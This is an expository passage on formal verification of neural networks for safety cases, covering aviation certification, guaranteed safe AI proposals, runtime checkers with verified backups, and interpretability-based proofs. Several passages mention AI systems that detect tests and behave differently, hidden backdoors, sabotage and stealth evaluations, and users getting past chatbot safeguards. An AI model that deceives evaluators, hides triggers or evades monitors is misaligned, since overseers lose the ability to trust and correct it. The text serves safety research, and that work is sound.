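The dynamics are sometimes learned as well. In the Lyapunov benchmark, a small ReLU network approximates the drone's equations of motion, which avoids sines and cosines that are harder to bound. In cersyve's robot dog task, the developers fitted a network directly to the motion of the robot and its controller together. The certificate is a proof about the fitted network. It carries over to the real machine if the network's error in predicting the next state never exceeds the disturbance that the certificate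 tolerates. That limit has to hold throughout the certified set, but a comparison with recorded motion tests it only at the recorded states.

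## What proofs about networks can add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies write safety cases for regulators in fields such as nuclear power and rail. A proof about a network can supply only part of this evidence.

Take a network that estimates how many flight hours an aircraft bearing has left. Its maker has to argue that no bearing will fail in flight because the network overestimated its life. A simple version of the argument has five steps:

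| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| For each range of sensor readings, engineers know the longest estimate that is safe | Tests and analysis of how bearings wear |
| Readings in service stay within those ranges | Flight records and a monitor on the aircraft |
| For all those readings, the network's estimate stays below the safe limit | Proof about the network |
| The installed program returns what the verified network would | Checks of the weights, rounding and hardware |
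| The maintenance crew replaces the bearing in time | Procedures and audits |

If all five steps hold, this kind of failure can't happen. Its probability is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each step is wrong:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 + p_5$$

A proof can bring $p_3$ close to zero, but leaves the other terms unchanged. Suppose the other four add up to 1 in 10,000. If testing alone could only get $p_3$ down to 1 in 1,000, the proof would lower the total from 11 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If testing had already reduced $p_3$ to one in a million, the proof would make almost no difference.

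### Aviation's first steps

Engineers who certify ordinary aircraft software trace each piece of code to a requirement and run tests until they have exercised all the code. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains that neither practice works for networks, because a few tests exercise all of a network's code and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Certifiers need another way to show that training hasn't introduced unintended behaviour.

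The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, the company that contributed the bearing-life networks to the competition, studied whether formal proof could fill this gap. Their report, *IPC Project ForMuLA* (April 2023), applies formal methods to a bearing-life network whose estimates support maintenance on the ground. It concludes that these methods can help meet several of EASA's certification objectives, including stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. The competition versions have at most 262,000 parameters, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

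The checks included monotonicity, which requires the estimate to move in the expected direction when the readings shift steadily. Engineers want this to hold for every input, but that is hard to prove. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced each global requirement with local ones around the points of a test set. They left for future work how closely the local proofs approximate the global requirement. Until someone shows this, the third step of the safety case holds only near the tested points.

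A verifier can cover the whole input space when a network has few inputs. Clavière, also at Collins, describes a method that uses input splitting to bound a network's error on inputs outside its training data. This suits networks that replace a known function, such as the ACAS Xu table. If the network's scores always stay within a known amount of the table's, the network can give different advice only where the table's best two scores are close. Engineers can examine those situations separately.

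Cofer suggests two ways to start using neural networks in aircraft. The first is to use them for functions whose failure would have only minor effects, where testing against requirements may be enough. The second is to use small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. He thinks these could qualify even for the most critical functions if engineers show that they have no unintended behaviour, by formal proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Networks that process images can't yet meet that standard.

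Failed proof attempts are also useful. Cofer reports that an analysis using the verifier Marabou confirmed that an aircraft controlled by a Boeing collision avoidance network always turns away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. The analysis also showed that the aircraft doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting joint guidance, ED-324/ARP6983. Cofer's outline of the 2023 draft has four stages: define the operating conditions and collect data, verify the trained network, implement it, and show that the implementation preserves the verified properties on the target hardware. Complete verification belongs mainly to the second stage. The fourth addresses the gap between a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic and the program that runs. After publishing its own guidance papers, EASA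 opened its first regulatory proposal on AI for public comment in November 2025.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A bearing has one job, and engineers know how it fails. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want comparable guarantees for AI systems that act in the world with much more freedom. Their proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
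- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model

The world model serves the same purpose as the aircraft or cart model in a closed-loop proof, but it covers a much wider range of effects. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide such a guarantee. Testers may miss a rare failure or a hidden backdoor, and an AI system that detects a test may behave differently during it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the situation with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a better theory of structures helped cut the rate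 to below 0.4% per decade.

The comparison with bridges supports modelling a system before building it, but their engineers had an easier modelling problem because a bridge doesn't search for loads that its designers forgot.

### Checking each action instead of the network

A verifier can approve each of an AI system's outputs before it takes effect, and a simpler backup can take over when approval fails. This design doesn't require a proof about the AI system's weights, and the part that needs a proof may be much smaller than the AI system.

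The cart from the previous section shows why this works. Its next position is $x^+ = 1.5x + u$, and a small verified controller keeps it within 1.5 of the target. Now let a huge, unverified planner propose the push $u$. A checker accepts the proposal only if

$$|1.5x + u| \le 1.5$$

and otherwise uses the verified controller. At $x = 1.2$, a proposal of no push would take the cart to 1.8, so the checker rejects it, and the backup moves the cart to 0.8. Every accepted push keeps the cart in the certified set, and so does every push from the backup. The cart therefore stays there however badly the planner behaves.

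The proof still depends on the model of the cart, and the checker can use up the backup's margin. The verified controller alone tolerates gusts of up to 0.25. But the checker may accept a push that takes the cart to exactly 1.5, where even the smallest gust can move it out of the set. To allow for gusts of 0.1, the checker has to lower its limit to 1.4.

Cofer describes an aircraft demonstration with the same design. A network and a backup planner propose ways to avoid an intruder, and a monitor predicts the resulting paths and chooses between the plans. The trials included a deliberately defective network. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop a more general checker called a gatekeeper.

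This design is most convincing when the checker can check the output directly. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a language model that translates programs from C to Rust. The specification requires the translated program to behave the same as the original and to be free of certain security flaws. A proof about the translated program is enough, so nobody has to verify the language model. For a chatbot that gives advice, refusing to answer is an easy backup, but the checker would need a formal definition of harmful advice.

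### The dispute over modelling the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that the necessary world models won't exist soon. His main comparison is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by software bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Removing the software risk would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

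He also says that advocates mostly expect proofs of zero failures. That misdescribes the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which also accepts limits on the probability of failure. But proving such a limit also requires a sound model, so his main objection remains.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe in the model stays safe for $n$ real steps with probability at least

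$$(1 - \epsilon)^n$$

For a system that acts once a second for an hour, keeping this above 99% requires $\epsilon$ to be below about 1 in 360,000. Showing that by observation, with 95% confidence, takes about 1.1 million steps (300 hours) without a wrong prediction. The situations observed in those hours must also resemble the ones that the AI system will create. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise ordinary testing for relying on this same assumption, and the formula still requires it, though for testing the world model instead of the AI system.

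The problem may still be easier to solve in an explicit world model. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and a world model could likewise be simpler than the system it is used to check. Outsiders can also challenge the model's assumptions, and a monitor can switch to the backup when the model's predictions start to fail.

Another of their replies is weaker. They argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But such a system needs only one plan that works and can correct its course, whereas the verifier's model has to be right about every output it might approve. An auditor also can't read an accurate model that is hidden in a network's weights.

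Human behaviour is particularly hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of actions that each person might take and proving safety for all of them. This avoids prediction but can stop the system from taking useful actions. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb might step out at any moment. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it could never pass close to the pedestrian at that speed.

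Researchers are also trying to train world models that verifiers can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that measure how far a learned model differs from the environment. But good average predictions aren't enough for safety. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, stresses that errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

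### Writing down harm

Dickson's example of DNA synthesis shows that the difficulty of verification depends on the specification. He argues that predicting whether an arbitrary sequence could harm people would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes of one minimal cell's life was at the limit of the field. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the proposal concerns a narrower question, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens.

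*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens among its early applications. A more ambitious example in the paper requires a limit on the risk from any given sequence. Dickson's objection is strong against the second example but doesn't apply to the first, because a program that compares orders with a list is an ordinary target for software verification. However, the proof wouldn't cover a new pathogen, or a customer who orders harmless-looking pieces from several machines.

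Harmful advice is even harder to specify, because people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could specify a measurable property that usually accompanies harm, but a capable AI system may find outputs that pass the test and still hurt someone. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They suggest that AI tools could help write and criticise specifications, and that engineers can sometimes specify the whole system when they can't specify a part.

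A self-driving car illustrates the second idea. Engineers can't specify its pedestrian detector, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is fairly easy to state in terms of positions. Proving it is harder, because the world model has to describe how the positions of real pedestrians produce camera images.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that such limits are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of checking meaning are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone doesn't establish this, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and tools still solve many useful queries. Ambiguity in the specification is a more serious obstacle because faster computers don't remove it.

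In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) values formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a mix of methods and expect narrow results, such as verified sensors and remote off-switches, to be useful even if the larger plan fails.

### Shorter proofs from a network's internal structure

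The methods in earlier sections treat a network as a list of weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm the weights implement, which a verifier could use to shorten a proof.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on small transformers trained to return the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each, a computer can run the network on all 16.8 million lists and get its exact accuracy. This soon becomes impossible as lists get longer. But the network attends most to the largest number and copies the number it attends to, and a proof can check these two facts in the weights without running every list.

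"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on small transformers from 151 training runs, each trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The proofs bound average accuracy over all possible lists, so they allow some wrong answers, unlike the guarantees in earlier sections.

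The main obstacle was small errors without any pattern. If a simple description of the weights is off by 0.01 in each of 64 places, a short proof must cover the worst case, where all the errors have the same sign and add up to 0.64. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.08. When the right answer leads by 0.5, the proof fails even though the network is almost certainly correct. Yip and colleagues (2024) later found a pattern in the ReLU layer of a network that does modular addition. The layer approximates an integral, and they used this to shorten the analysis, which is encouraging, but this network is also tiny.

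The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is looking for a way to avoid these errors by using estimates instead of proofs. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies estimates that treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. In the example above, such an estimate would be roughly 0.08.

The estimate can also be too low, which is the dangerous direction. In the two-unit network, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be random numbers between −1 and 1. The chance that $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1 is 1/8, and the chance that $x_2$ is positive is 1/2. Treating these events as independent gives a 1/16 chance of both. But $x_1$ is at most 1, so the sum can exceed 1 only if $x_2$ is positive, and the true chance is 1/8. An explanation that includes this connection corrects the estimate. In a large network, nobody knows how many such connections are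 missing from the explanation.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in random samples. One searches for inputs that cause the rare output and corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. The other extrapolates from the network's internal values on ordinary inputs. On small language models, both beat plain sampling, and searching did best. This is disappointing for hidden triggers, because the search may not find them.

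Another option is to replace the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a tool that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and produced Python code for the same algorithm. His group then proved that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The proof applies to the extracted algorithm, so a system benefits from it by running that code instead of the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and nobody has extracted a complete program of this kind from a large language model.

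### What AI developers use instead

Developers currently base their safety arguments about large models on evidence other than proofs. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argues that Claude Opus 4 poses a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through sabotage. It draws on tests of the model's behaviour, limits on its abilities and monitoring of its use. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, test whether models have the skills to deceive their developers without getting caught. If a model fails these tests, the result supports a safety case based on inability, but that argument no longer holds for a later model that passes.

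Neither argument includes a proof that a model's weights rule out harmful behaviour. Proofs could more easily support claims about the software around a model, such as that a sandboxed program cannot open a network connection. Engineers can state that condition precisely, and proving it doesn't require predicting what the model will try.
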